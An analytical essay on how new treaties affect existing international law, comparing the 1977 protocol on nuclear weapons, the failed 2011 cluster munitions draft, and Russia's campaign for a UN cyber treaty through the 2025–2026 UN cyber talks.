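The International Court of Justice confirmed these limits in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which held that the protocol had "in no way replaced" the customary rules that apply to all weapons. Britain told the Court that it had always accepted that the general principles of the law of war apply to nuclear weapons. In 2013 the American government instructed its planners to apply the principles of distinction and proportionality to nuclear plans. When Ireland joined the protocol in 1999, it responded to the nuclear powers' declarations with its own, which stated that nuclear weapons remain subject to existing law even if the protocol does not directly govern them.

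Some uncertainty remains about which rules were new. The protocol was the first treaty to set out in detail the rule against attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, but Britain and the United States accept that rule as custom. The protocol's ban on bombing a whole city because it contains several separate military targets is more open to dispute, and a government could call such a rule new to escape it. This is still far narrower than claiming a gap in the law, because the nuclear powers denied only that a new treaty covered their weapons. Civilians missed some extra protection from nuclear weapons without losing any they already had.

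### The cluster munitions draft of 2011

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in flight and scatters many small explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Some submunitions fail to explode and can kill or maim people decades later. Talks on new limits began within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2003, according to Grip's *Limiting conventional arms for humanitarian reasons*. In 2006 six parties, including Austria, Ireland and Mexico, asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol but did not get one. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo for talks in which no state would have a veto. These led in May 2008 to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of nearly all such weapons.

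China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States stayed out of the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Article 36's *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, a timeline by a British campaign group, says that in 2007 the United States responded to Norway's initiative by reversing its position and calling for a CCW negotiation. The CCW's parties agreed to negotiate in 2008, and by 2011 a chairman from the Philippines had a draft ready for their review conference in Geneva.

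The June version of the United Nations' *Draft Protocol on cluster munitions* (2011) would have forbidden states to use, acquire, stockpile or transfer munitions made before 1980. It would also have forbidden later ones unless they had at least one safeguard, such as a self-destruct device, or fell under narrow exceptions, such as one for weapons against ships. A government that could not immediately comply with the rule on later munitions could have postponed the bans on using and keeping them for eight years, and then for another four. Under the draft, an army would have had to retire a rocket made in 1975 immediately. It could have kept firing one made in 1985 for up to twelve years if the rocket had no safeguard, or indefinitely if it had a self-destruct device. The 2008 ban, which has a few exceptions for advanced weapons, generally covers all three.

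A revision of 23 November, also published as the United Nations' *Draft Protocol on Cluster Munitions* (2011), kept the twelve-year period but narrowed what states could do during it. They could use cluster munitions without safeguards only to defend their own territory or honour existing security agreements, and only with approval from a senior commander or political authority. Both versions included a savings clause that preserved the rights and duties of states that had joined the 2008 ban, and another that ruled out any reading that detracted from IHL.

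The main argument for the draft was that it would bind the countries that owned the weapons. In the American delegation's opening speech, *Now is the Time to Conclude a Legally Binding CCW Protocol*, Spector (2011) said that countries outside the 2008 ban held 85 to 90% of the world's stockpiles. The pre-1980 rule alone would have covered more than 2 million of America's roughly 6 million cluster munitions, which Spector said was more than the 2008 ban had prohibited for all its members combined. Ukraine expected the protocol to outlaw more than 60% of the 700,000 tons it had inherited from the Soviet Union.

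Opponents thought these numbers overstated what the draft would achieve. Steve Goose of the Cluster Munition Coalition, a campaign group, pointed out that weapons from before 1980 were reaching the end of their shelf life anyway. Human Rights Watch (2011) added that several big producers and users, including France, Germany and Britain, had already joined the ban, so the draft was not the only way to bind such countries. It also argued that the draft would require nothing of the United States beyond its existing national policy. Grip agrees that the draft resembled American rules in key respects and would have imposed few new conditions.

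But a government can drop a national policy much more easily than a treaty. In 2008 the Pentagon promised that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded, but it abandoned that deadline in November 2017. From 2023 the United States sent Ukraine artillery shells whose submunitions had no self-destruct device. The draft protocol on cluster munitions would have forbidden its parties to transfer such shells. It might therefore have restrained the United States more than its critics expected, if the Senate had approved it, which would have taken 67 votes.

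Critics also argued that a weak treaty would make a banned weapon respectable again. In the United Nations' *Summary record of the 3rd meeting* (2012), Ecuador warned that a new IHL treaty would, for the first time, protect people less than an existing one. Jakob Kellenberger, the ICRC's president, told the same meeting that states would probably invest for the long term in munitions with a single safeguard, a type known to fail often. He had already called the draft "a step backwards" in a Reuters interview, which The Jerusalem Post published as *ICRC chief says proposed cluster bomb pact is weak*.

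In the US State Department briefing *CCW Protocol on Cluster Munitions Would Have Immediate and Tangible Humanitarian Effect* (2011), legal adviser Harold Koh defended the proposed protocol against its critics. He said that members of the 2008 ban on cluster munitions would remain bound by it, while countries that would never join the ban would accept some rules where they had none. France, a member of the ban, also saw value in the protocol. It compared the protocol to a limit on gas emissions, which does not make pollution up to that limit legitimate.

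Koh was right that the savings clause preserved the duties of states already bound, but it could not protect the ban's chance of becoming customary law and so binding the large holders too. In its closing speech, Israel insisted that the 2008 ban could not be the basis of a customary rule, and that states outside it were bound only by the general principles of IHL. India called the use of cluster munitions lawful if it respected IHL. A UN protocol that set conditions for using them, ratified by most of the world's large military powers, would have been strong evidence for both positions. The critics were therefore defending a rule that was still forming, while the supporters were offering limits that would have started to apply much sooner. How one judges the draft depends largely on whether one expected the ban to spread.

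On the last afternoon, 25 November, the United States tried to address the criticism. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011) shows that Spector proposed deleting the word "use" from the main prohibitions, so that nobody could read the protocol as authorising use. He also proposed deleting an article, added during the conference, that restated the ban on attacking civilians. The article expressed settled law, but it would have been out of place in a protocol that no longer dealt with use, and a separate article still required full compliance with IHL.

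The amendments exposed a problem that rewording could not solve. If the protocol set conditions for use, opponents would say that it legitimised the weapon, and if it left use out, it would not restrict the attacks that kill people. After a fifty-minute break, Costa Rica spoke for 50 states and rejected the new text because it did not address use. The president asked whether any party opposed adoption. Honduras replied that it was surprised by the question, and the conference removed the protocol from its final document. As Israel complained, some of the 50 states were not parties to the CCW, but under the consensus rule a single party's objection was enough. Norway, which had earlier negotiated outside the CCW to avoid that rule, joined its allies in using it to block the protocol.

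France's delegate called the outcome a gamble that the 2008 ban would be enough. The results so far are mixed. The ban did not weaken in law, and Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) counts 124 countries as members, a figure that appears to include those that have signed but not ratified. None of the six large holders outside the ban in 2011 has joined, however, and Human Rights Watch reports rising civilian casualties. ICRC (2025) counted only three ratifications since 2020, and noted that a member had withdrawn for the first time, citing security. (The member was Lithuania.)

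### What decided each case

| | Seabed mining, 1994 | Nuclear weapons, 1977 | Cluster munitions, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sought the change | Industrial states, above all the United States | The United States, Britain and France, after the ICRC had left the subject out | The United States, with most other large holders |
| What was at stake | Contractors' duty to sell mining technology | Whether stricter rules on attack would cover nuclear weapons | The 2008 ban's authority and its chance of becoming custom |
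| What allowed or blocked it | Developing states needed industrial states to join | Other states accepted the omission to get a protocol | 50 states objected under the consensus rule |
| The earlier rule afterwards | A softer duty to cooperate replaced it | Older custom still applied | The ban stayed intact, with the large holders outside |

In the seabed mining and nuclear weapons cases, the states that wanted a change could withhold their participation, which the others needed. An Authority without mining countries would have had few contracts, and a protocol that interfered with nuclear deterrence would have lost most of NATO. In 2011 the members of the cluster munitions ban already had the treaty they wanted, so they could let the talks fail without losing any legal protection. The same was not true for people living near wars fought by states with large stockpiles.

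### Theories of rival treaties and forums

Surabhi Ranganathan, a legal scholar, argues in *Strategically Created Treaty Conflicts and the Politics of International Law* (2014) that states sometimes make a treaty because it conflicts with an older one, hoping to force a change in the older regime. In 1984, eight industrial countries made an arrangement that showed they could mine the seabed without the Authority, which made the Convention's supporters more willing to bargain. The seabed is one of Ranganathan's case studies, so its good fit with her theory is not independent evidence for it.

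The cluster munitions case fits Ranganathan's tactic less well. A state that ratified both treaties could have obeyed both by following the stricter one, and the United States backed a savings clause to prevent a legal conflict. The remaining conflict was political, over which treaty set the standard. In the nuclear case, the governments concerned wrote declarations to keep the new rules from applying to their nuclear weapons, which is closer to the opposite of Ranganathan's tactic.

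Laurence Helfer, an American law professor, describes a less confrontational tactic in *Regime Shifting* (2004), in which states that dislike the rules in one forum take the subject to another where they expect to do better. In his main example, rich countries moved intellectual property from a specialised UN agency to trade talks, where they could offer access to their markets in return for concessions. Poorer countries later took parts of the subject to forums on health, biodiversity and human rights.

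The cluster munitions negotiations fit Helfer's theory in two ways. Norway moved the subject to a forum without a veto to get a stronger rule, and the United States then tried to revive the subject in the forum Norway had left. The seabed talks also moved, from a UN preparatory commission in which developing countries had a majority to the Secretary-General's informal consultations. But the theory doesn't predict whether a move will strengthen or weaken the law. In 2007, an observer who knew only that Norway was taking a weapons issue out of an established UN forum might well have suspected it of trying to evade the existing rules. The proposed texts are a better guide, and they differed in whether they would strengthen or weaken the law.

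In *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane describe the wider pattern, in which a dissatisfied coalition uses another institution, old or new, to challenge the rules of an established one. It is hard to say which institution was the established one in the cluster munitions case, because Norway's process challenged the CCW if the account starts in 2003, while the CCW draft challenged the ban if it starts in 2008.

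Their account is more useful on bargaining power because it considers what each coalition can do if it does not get its way. Industrial states could do without the Law of the Sea Convention's seabed chapter more easily than the Authority could do without them, so the chapter changed. In the cluster munitions talks, both sides could do without a protocol, and they did not agree on one. The nuclear powers needed no rival institution because everyone knew they could refuse to join Additional Protocol I.

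Radoslav Dimitrov's *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (2020) examines bodies that governments give no power to make or carry out policy. In his view, such bodies hide the failure of negotiations and relieve the pressure for real action. One of his examples is the UN Forum on Forests, which governments created after they failed to agree on a forest treaty. The cluster munitions draft would have obliged its members to destroy millions of weapons and clear contaminated land, so it was not empty in this sense. It came closest to being empty on the last afternoon, when the American amendments removed its provisions on use.

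The Enterprise, the Authority's mining company, is the most likely example in the three cases of a body that governments meant to achieve nothing, but even this is doubtful. The 1994 agreement kept it in existence but released governments from their duty to pay for its first mine, and assigned its work to the Authority's secretariat until it could operate through joint ventures. More than thirty years later it has not mined anything. However, nobody could mine nodules at a profit in 1994, and the agreement requires the Authority to consider making the Enterprise independent once it approves another miner's plan to begin production.

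## The claim that cyberspace needs its own treaty

The disputes over seabed mining, nuclear weapons and cluster munitions were about how a new text would affect an older rule. Russia's case for a cyber treaty begins with doubts about whether the older rules fully cover computer networks.

### The argument, step by step

In its *Statement by the Russian Delegation at the Seventh Session* (Permanent Mission of the Russian Federation to the United Nations, 2024), Russia's delegation argued that the features of digital technology rule out the "automatic and full application" of existing law. It said that networks cross borders, users can stay anonymous, victims struggle to identify attackers, products may contain hidden functions or flaws, and the same tools serve civilian and military purposes. According to the delegation, states had agreed only that universally accepted principles apply, such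 as sovereign equality, non-interference and the ban on force, and had not agreed how to apply even those. It concluded that this left many gaps, which states could fill only by writing new rules, preferably in one binding treaty open to all.

Gronke and Steinbrecher list Russia and Iran among the states that told the cyber OEWG of 2021–2025 that only a universal treaty can make states accountable for breaking international law through ICTs. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Dangers of a New Russian Proposal for a UN Convention*, Valentin Weber reports that both took this position in March 2023, even on attacks on critical infrastructure in peacetime. With this argument, the call for new law begins to weaken existing law, because if Russia and Iran were right, a government could switch off a neighbour's power grid and not be accountable for it until the treaty came into force.

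The claim that existing law does not apply "automatically" to cyberspace is ambiguous, which makes the argument look stronger than it is. It can mean that lawyers have to work out how a general rule fits a new kind of case, which nobody at the UN disputes. It can also mean that a rule doesn't bind a state in a new field until the state agrees that it does. Few governments would defend this second meaning openly, since it would let a state use any new weapon without legal limits until it agreed to them.

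### Agreement in 2013 and 2015, collapse in 2017

Russia raised the subject at the UN in 1998, when its foreign minister warned that information weapons might come to rival weapons of mass destruction in their effects. That December, the General Assembly adopted a mild Russian resolution without a vote. According to *UN Norms*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Russia suggested an expert group after an early proposal failed to win consensus. The first Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) ended in 2005 without a report.

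The main advance came in 2013, when fifteen experts, including those from Russia, China and the United States, accepted that international law applies to states' use of information and communications technologies. They specifically mentioned sovereignty, human rights and state responsibility. In 2015 a group of twenty added a list of Charter principles, including the ban on force, and noted the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction. These are the core of international humanitarian law, but the experts did not name that body of law, self-defence or countermeasures (otherwise unlawful acts by which a victim tries to make a wrongdoer stop). Instead, they referred to a right to take measures consistent with international law, wording they could all accept.

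The next group, of 25 experts, tried to be more explicit and broke up in June 2017 without a report. Gronke and Steinbrecher note that this was partly because the experts disagreed over how the law applies. Cuba's expert said publicly that the draft treated malicious uses of computers as equivalent to an armed attack, and so opened the way to military self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter. He also rejected its wording on countermeasures and said that applying IHL would legitimise war in cyberspace. His American counterpart replied that governments unwilling to affirm these rules seemed to believe that nothing limits what they may do online.

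Cuba's objection to IHL is weaker than its objections to self-defence and countermeasures. Those two allow a state that believes it is a victim to retaliate, and a small country near a hostile superpower has good reason to fear retaliation based on a mistaken accusation. IHL does not authorize retaliation. It applies once fighting has begun, whoever started it, and protects Cuban hospitals as much as American ones. But the report needed consensus as a whole, so the text on protecting civilians was lost along with the text on self-defence and countermeasures.

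Later reports repaired most of the damage. In 2021 the first OEWG and the sixth GGE each reaffirmed that international law applies, and the GGE mentioned IHL for the first time, noting that it applies only in armed conflict. Russia joined the consensus on both reports. But its 2024 statement said states agreed only that universally accepted *principles* of international law apply, a limit the 2013 experts had not included. That description leaves out many detailed rules, such as those on protecting the wounded or on when a state is responsible for a contractor's acts. If other governments adopted it, existing law would cover less, even though no one had amended it.

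### What Russia's outline leaves out about war

In March 2023 Russia submitted its outline of a convention on international information security to the cyber OEWG. Two months later Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria circulated the text in the General Assembly in the United Nations' *Letter dated 15 May 2023* (2023). An unofficial translation of the outline, the *Updated Concept of the Convention of the United Nations*, runs to nine pages. The outline lists only possible provisions, so an omission is weaker evidence than it would be in a finished treaty. But most of the items cite earlier UN documents, so a reader can check what the outline took from them and what it left out.

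The outline does not mention IHL, self-defence or countermeasures, although its introduction warns that states are increasingly likely to use ICTs in future conflicts. The omission looks deliberate. The outline cites two items from one paragraph of the 2021 expert report, (b) on sovereignty and (g) on accusations against states, but not item (e), under which the UN Charter applies in its entirety, or item (f), on IHL. It also cites the 2015 report's passage on accusations, but not the four humanitarian principles in the same paragraph. An earlier Russian draft, from 2011, accepted that IHL limits the means of "information warfare" and recognised a right of self-defence against a reliably identified attacker.

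Russia's stated reason for keeping IHL out is that states do not agree on whether malicious use of ICTs can be an armed attack, so there is no ground for judging it under IHL. Lumiste (2023), an Estonian legal scholar, points out in *There and Back Again?* that this objection merges the law on when states may use force with the law on how they must fight. It is an open question whether a computer operation alone could start an armed conflict. But nobody has to settle that question when two armies are already fighting with tanks and missiles, because IHL governs the whole conflict, including any hacking that goes with it.

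IHL and the Charter would still bind states whether or not the outline mentioned them, but the outline would make it easier to argue that their limits do not fully apply. For example, Russia proposes a rule against intentionally damaging critical infrastructure, without distinguishing peace from war. In war, IHL allows attacks, within limits, on a power station that supplies an army, and forbids attacks on a working hospital. A military lawyer reading only the new rule could not tell which of these limits remained, and Russia could cite years of its own statements to argue that they had never fully applied.

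Drafters can avoid this problem with one sentence confirming that existing law applies. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the Soviet Union helped to write, requires states to follow international law, including the UN Charter, in their space activities. Russia's outline for a cyberspace treaty has no such article and no savings clause.

### Accusations and proxies

Russia's outline partly restates existing law on attribution. A state is responsible for what its officials do and for what others do on its instructions or under its control. It is not responsible merely because an attack came from its territory, and the outline would forbid accusations based on that fact alone. The International Court of Justice took a similar view in 1949, in a case about mines that damaged British warships in Albanian waters. However, because Albania had exclusive control of the place where direct proof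 would be, the Court also let the victim rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, which Russia's outline does not provide for.

The larger change is that the outline would make "unsubstantiated accusations" inadmissible, particularly as grounds for sanctions. The UN experts had asked only that states substantiate their accusations. Australia, Denmark and France maintain that no rule obliges a state to publish its evidence, according to Gronke and Steinbrecher. The outline does not specify who would decide whether an accusation was substantiated.

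Suppose hackers in country A shut down a water company's pumps in country B for two days, and B has intercepted a message from A's security service ordering the attack. Today B can accuse A, expel its diplomats and keep the intercept secret. If B goes on to take countermeasures and has blamed the wrong state, it must answer for that mistake. Under Russia's proposed rule, A could reply that the accusation was itself a breach unless B produced the intercept, which would show A how B had been listening.

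The outline would also help B by obliging states to set up mechanisms to prevent computer attacks from their territory, to help trace the source, and not to commit wrongful acts through intermediaries. At present, states have a voluntary norm against knowingly letting others use their territory for such acts, and governments disagree about whether a legal duty of due diligence already requires this. If the hackers were ordinary criminals whom A tolerated but did not direct, a binding duty would give B a much better claim than it has now. Russia would also make other voluntary norms binding, such as the one against harming another country's emergency computer response teams.

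But these do not seem to be the rules Russia wants most. At the working group's sixth session, in December 2023, Russian delegate Irina Tyazhlova proposed discussing four items from the outline: each state's right to govern its national information space, a ban on using ICTs against sovereignty or to interfere in internal affairs, a ban on unsubstantiated accusations, and the peaceful settlement of disputes. She did not include the duties on proxies and critical infrastructure. One innocent explanation is that delegates were looking for new norms, and those two already existed in voluntary form.

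### Free expression and control of information

Russia's outline affirms freedom of expression and refers to the 1966 Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It permits restrictions that follow national legislation and protect reputations, national security, public order, health or morals. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Weber objects to the grounds of security, public order and morals, but these come from the Covenant. Article 19(3) of the Covenant allows a restriction only if the law provides for it and it is "necessary" for one of those purposes. The outline is weaker because it omits the requirement of necessity. It cites Article 19(2), which contains the right, but not Article 19(3).

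For example, a government at war might make it a crime to publish casualty figures online. The Covenant would require it to show that the ban was necessary, while the outline would require only a statute and a security purpose. The drafters also dropped the phrase "regardless of frontiers", which protects people who seek news from abroad. Portugal stressed that phrase to the UN in July 2026. The Covenant would still bind its parties, and a court would probably try to read the two texts together, but the government could cite a second UN treaty when criticized.

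Other provisions concern what people may read. States would have a sovereign right to manage their "information and cultural space" under national law, whereas the experts of 2021 had recognised their jurisdiction over the ICT *infrastructure* on their territory. The outline lists as threats information that harms a country's "spiritual, moral and cultural environment" and endangers its citizens, and the lack of mechanisms to ensure "de-anonymization" online. Weber suspects that Russia wants to legitimise domestic surveillance. Whatever the intention, a government that already required internet users to register under their real names could cite the passage on de-anonymization as UN support for that rule.

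A further provision would require states to abstain from smear campaigns and "hostile propaganda" meant to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. Similar wording appears in a non-binding General Assembly declaration of 1981, which most Western states voted against. Existing law prohibits coercive intervention and, in the Covenant, propaganda for war, but it does not protect a government from hostile coverage by a foreign state's broadcaster. Portugal also wants states to fight foreign disinformation, but by identifying artificial behaviour (presumably fake accounts and the like) and leaving the content alone.

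### The debate of July 2026

By the time the Global Mechanism discussed international law on 22 July 2026, the agenda had been in dispute for months. At the organising session in March, according to Digital Watch, Iran and Russia wanted the agenda's wording to match one paragraph of the founding document more exactly, and the EU and Canada refused. On the morning of 22 July, 45 delegations spoke about international law. Five of them (Russia, Iran, China, Cuba and Venezuela) asked for a new binding instrument, according to the unofficial, machine-generated United Nations transcript.

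Russia's main evidence was the UN Convention against Cybercrime. Iran stated what Russia had implied, that states would not have needed to negotiate the convention if they had thought existing law sufficient for every challenge. Iran added that many countries had passed new domestic laws on cybersecurity, data and digital platforms.

The convention mainly covers which acts countries treat as crimes and how their police cooperate, so a gap in its rules is not evidence that the UN Charter leaves governments free to attack one another's power grids. States have also written treaties against hijacking aircraft, and nobody takes them to mean that the Charter's ban on force does not cover aircraft. Domestic data laws bind companies and citizens, and are weak evidence of what states owe each other.

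Russia also wanted to make the voluntary norms of state behaviour binding, arguing that states can observe a voluntary rule but can "implement" only a treaty obligation. It was willing to discuss a checklist of practical steps as long as this did not lead to some states reporting to others, which it considered contrary to the principles of the Charter. Russia's own proposed convention would include a verification mechanism, so Russia was offering checks only as part of a treaty. Opinio Juris' *International Cyber Law Strategy for the UN Global Mechanism* (2026) instead proposes that, without waiting for a treaty, states report on how they apply existing law and the forum then review their practice, as the UN Human Rights Council periodically does with each country's record.

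Cuba argued that a computer operation is not an armed attack because it lacks the physical characteristics of one, and that equating the two would allow states to invoke self-defence. It said attribution is easy to manipulate because no impartial body can establish where an attack came from. It was also dissatisfied with voluntary norms, which states flout without legal consequences. These are reasons to want a treaty that creates an impartial investigator, and the complaint about impunity is hard to dismiss. They do not support Cuba's refusal to accept the automatic application of IHL, which contains no right of self-defence.

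China accepted the Charter's principles as the cornerstone and called for "greater prudence" on IHL. It said the involvement of large technology companies in wars makes it even harder to tell civilians from combatants. That is a real difficulty, but under an existing IHL rule, civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. States disagree about which kinds of technical help count. China called Russia's outline a very good basis for discussion, though the outline mentions neither technology companies' part in wars nor the distinction between civilians and combatants.

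Venezuela thinks states must gradually adapt the law to cyberspace. It wanted the treaty to cover all five subjects on the forum's agenda and every decision to be made by consensus. A treaty on those terms might be decades away, and in Venezuela's view the application of existing law would remain under study until then.

Brazil gave the most useful answer. It sees no conflict between existing law and a later specific treaty, so in its view nobody has to deny that existing law applies in order to get a treaty. In response to the fear that international humanitarian law (IHL) would militarise cyberspace, Brazil observed that, by the same reasoning, the existence of IHL would legitimise the use of force everywhere.

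Cameroon and Malawi held that those who claim existing law has gaps must prove it. Malawi thought the most significant gap was between what states have agreed to do and what they actually do, and that closing it would improve security more than debating duties that many states are not yet equipped to perform. Both countries were willing to consider new obligations if the law did turn out to have gaps.

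Tonga, speaking for 15 members of the Pacific Islands Forum, warned against moving too quickly towards new obligations while many governments lack the lawyers to engage with existing ones. Kiribati, which had found the cybercrime negotiations a heavy burden, said: "Our position is not opposition. It is sequence." It saw the cybercrime convention as a reason to wait, whereas Russia and Iran had cited it as a reason to negotiate more treaties. One of Kiribati's three delegates was the official who would write its national position on international law, and that official also had to cover every other cyber subject.

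France said new binding standards were of secondary importance and noted that few states see them as a priority. Ukraine, which has faced years of Russian cyber operations, went further than most. It opposed any new rules, binding or not, and wanted states held accountable for breaking existing ones.

Outside experts had less say than they could have had. According to another United Nations transcript, a youth group told the afternoon meeting that governments had objected to more than 60 non-governmental bodies without giving reasons. Britain regretted the exclusion of the University of Exeter, whose scholars had written a handbook for states preparing national positions. MGIMO, Moscow's diplomatic university, did attend and argued for binding agreements. At an online meeting five days earlier, NAIIS, a Russian information security association, had called progress towards such agreements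 the forum's most important function.

### Who has published a position

Estonia told the July meeting that the published positions of over 100 states confirm that a substantial body of law already applies in cyberspace. The number is accurate, but it includes states covered only by a regional position. According to Gronke and Steinbrecher, 37 states have published positions of their own, 23 of them by December 2021, twelve more during the OEWG, and Belgium and Slovenia after it. The African Union's common position of 2024 covers 55 members, and the European Union's declaration of the same year covers 27. Sixteen of the 37 states belong to one of these organisations, and adding the other 21 brings the total to 103.

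Those 21 include Russia, China, Iran, Cuba and Pakistan, and some of the published positions support the gap claim. Many of the rest are collective, and the African Group reminded the meeting that each state keeps the right to set out its own view. The 103 are therefore weaker evidence of customary law than the same number of separate, detailed statements would be.

No government now seems to argue that cyberspace is outside the law. Iran told the July meeting that it "fully recognizes" that the Charter's purposes and principles apply to states' use of information and communications technologies, and China and Cuba invoked the same principles. Governments still disagree about international humanitarian law, self-defence, state responsibility, and whether a state must stop others from misusing its networks.

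### How much of the gap claim holds

Claims that existing law has a gap are sometimes correct. In 1899 Germany's highest court held that tapping a power line was not theft, because theft under the criminal code applied only to physical things and electricity was not one. Parliament had to create a new offence the following year. Data may pose a similar problem in war. Deleting a city's tax records damages nothing physical, and governments disagree about whether civilian data is among the "objects" protected by international humanitarian law.

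In July, the ICRC opened its *Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026) by stating that military use of ICTs in armed conflict must already comply with IHL. It then asked states to concentrate on the limits IHL sets on operations that cause non-physical damage, and to consider whether existing law protects people sufficiently from increasingly autonomous cyber tools or whether additional limits are needed. A state that argues in this order can identify gaps in the law without weakening the rules that already apply.

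Supporters of existing law sometimes understate how hard attribution is. Attackers route their operations through third countries, and few states have the means to trace them. Indonesia, which has no doubt that the Charter applies, told the July meeting that attribution needs objective technical standards and must never be used as a political tool. South Korea, which opposes a treaty, acknowledged that anonymity, speed and the role of non-state actors make it difficult to respond to attacks.

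Most of these problems concern evidence, though, and a law can apply to an act even when nobody can prove who committed it. A treaty would not by itself make an anonymous attacker easier to find. An international body that investigated incidents might, and Cuba and Nicaragua proposed one during the OEWG. Russia's outline does not include one, despite Russia's concern about false accusations. Lumiste doubts that Russia would submit to such a body even if it agreed to create one, because the Soviet Union long resisted outside supervision of the laws of war.

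With proxies, both the law and the evidence are uncertain. A state is responsible for what hackers do on its orders, but it may escape responsibility for hackers it merely shelters, depending on whether due diligence is a legal duty. A short treaty on that question alone would help victims and could leave the Charter, IHL and human rights law unchanged.

Existing law also does little to restrict espionage, because no general rule of international law forbids spying as such. RUSI notes that UN negotiations routinely leave it out. Russia's outline lists the unauthorised use of another state's information resources as a threat, but proposes no specific rule against it. The outline therefore does little about one of the widest gaps in the law, while offering governments a good deal on accusations and hostile information, where the case that a gap exists is weaker.

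The wish for binding rules may still be sincere. Lumiste describes a Russian legal tradition that trusts treaties more than custom because states consent to treaties expressly. In that tradition, asking for a treaty is the normal way to make law. Lumiste also thinks that Russia is strongest in operations below the level of armed force, and may hope to bind its adversaries in war without feeling bound itself. Both explanations could be true, but the second is a guess about Russia's motives.

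Russia accuses Western states of preferring voluntary norms so that they remain free to act. Some of these states do have advanced cyber forces and would lose options under a strict treaty. Britain told the July meeting that states have the right to exercise cyber capabilities within the limits of the law, and a well-drafted treaty could make those limits more precise.

Many developing countries belong to neither of the two camps that interface's *From launch to delivery* describes in the UN talks, one around Russia and China and the other around Western states. In October 2022, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, 112 states voted for a Russian-led resolution on the future forum and 157 for a rival one from France and Egypt. The UN has 193 members, so at least 76 (112 + 157 − 193) voted for both.

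A government can want a treaty because voluntary norms have not protected it, and lose nothing by insisting on existing law until it gets one. Viet Nam, for example, backed the idea of new binding rules during the OEWG and also co-sponsored papers affirming that IHL, human rights law and state responsibility already apply.

The claim that existing law leaves a gap could next be tested on 7–11 December 2026, when the Global Mechanism's thematic groups are due to meet (Global Partners Digital, 2026). Many delegations want the groups to work through realistic scenarios, such as an attack on a hospital's network. Russia saw some value in scenarios in 2024 because it expected them to show that existing rules cannot regulate the field comprehensively. If the groups use such scenarios, delegations that claim a gap will have to name the missing rule, and their opponents will have to show which existing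 rule applies.

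## What was traded out of the UN cyber reports

The Global Mechanism has two thematic groups, one covering the forum's whole agenda and the other covering help for states with weak cyber defences. The draft founding text also provided for a group dedicated to international law until the final week of negotiations in July 2025, when negotiators removed it along with several other passages on existing law. The long campaign for a cyber treaty contributed substantially to these cuts.

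### The drafts and the adopted text

The second OEWG worked by consensus, and its last report had to sum up five years of talks and set the rules for the permanent forum that would follow. The chair, Singapore's ambassador Burhan Gafoor, wrote every version himself after listening to governments. He issued a Zero Draft, Rev. 1 in late June 2025, a shorter Rev. 2 during the final week, and the text that states adopted on the morning of 11 July.

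| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Whether existing law applies | States reaffirm that it does | States reaffirm that it does |
| When a computer operation counts as force | When its scale and effects match a conventional use of force (Zero Draft only) | No test |
| 2024 Red Cross conference resolution | Cited | Not cited |
| Statement by Russia and co-sponsors | Cited | Not cited |
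| New binding obligations | Mentioned as a possibility | Mentioned as a possibility, "if appropriate" |
| Thematic group on law | Proposed in Rev. 1 | None |
| Checklist for the voluntary norms | States adopt it | States keep discussing it |

The test for the use of force was the first to be removed. CADE's *OEWG Chair releases Zero Draft and Rev 1 of the Final Report*, a comparison by a civil society project, interprets the removal as a sign that states did not agree on what counts as force in cyberspace. Several delegations unsuccessfully asked Gafoor to restore the test.

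The reference to the Red Cross resolution stayed in the drafts longer. Governments and the Red Cross movement adopted the resolution together in October 2024, without a vote, according to the ICRC. Rev. 1 cited it alongside the African Union's and European Union's positions on the law and a statement by Russia and its co-sponsors. Some states opposed citing the Russian statement because it did not explain how international law applies.

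### How far the evidence supports a swap

Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says some governments wanted references to a proposed treaty removed. In her account, the chair balanced this by also removing the Red Cross resolution and earlier agreed language reaffirming that international law applies. Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) also reports that the reaffirmation disappeared. *UN Cyber OEWG Ends after Five-Year Run*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, says the report leaves out the applicability of international humanitarian law.

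The adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), contradicts much of this. In paragraphs 5 and 39, states reaffirm that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies. Paragraph 41 adds that "existing obligations under international law are applicable to States' ICT-related activity". Russia joined the consensus on this wording, which is broader than its 2024 claim that states had agreed only on universally accepted principles.

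The report also refers to IHL, though in weaker form. Paragraph 40 quotes the 2021 experts' passage on it, including their call for more study of how its principles apply. Paragraph 42 lists it among the subjects on which states "expressed views, without prejudice to their positions". Switzerland and the United States welcomed the references to IHL, while El Salvador complained that the report had no meaningful reference to it. Both reactions are reasonable, since the report records that states discussed IHL but does not specify what IHL forbids.

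The treaty proposal also survived in paragraph 43, which notes the possibility of additional binding obligations and the need to consider whether the law has gaps.

So the trade was narrower than Pytlak suggests, and the best evidence for it is the list of documents in Rev. 1. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025), an automatic summary of the debate on 7 July, reports that the European Union, speaking for 37 states, thought the draft gave too much weight to proposals without consensus. Iran wanted the references to IHL deleted, and Cuba repeated its 2017 objection to them. Digital Watch's summary of the next day's meeting reports that the United States and Japan objected to paragraph 41 because it mixed consensus and non-consensus documents. Deleting only the Russian statement would have invited an objection from Russia. By the end of the week the whole list was gone, along with two papers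 on the law by groups of states from several regions.

Nobody has published a record of an explicit bargain, and Gafoor gave another reason for cutting. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he told delegates that many of them had asked for a shorter report and that he had cut it from about 45 pages to 28. But his remarks on the last morning fit Pytlak's account well. He warned that "the more we add, the more we lose the balance" and that every request for a change would bring a counter-request, according to the United Nations transcript of that meeting. No one objected, and the group adopted the report after three delegations had spoken.

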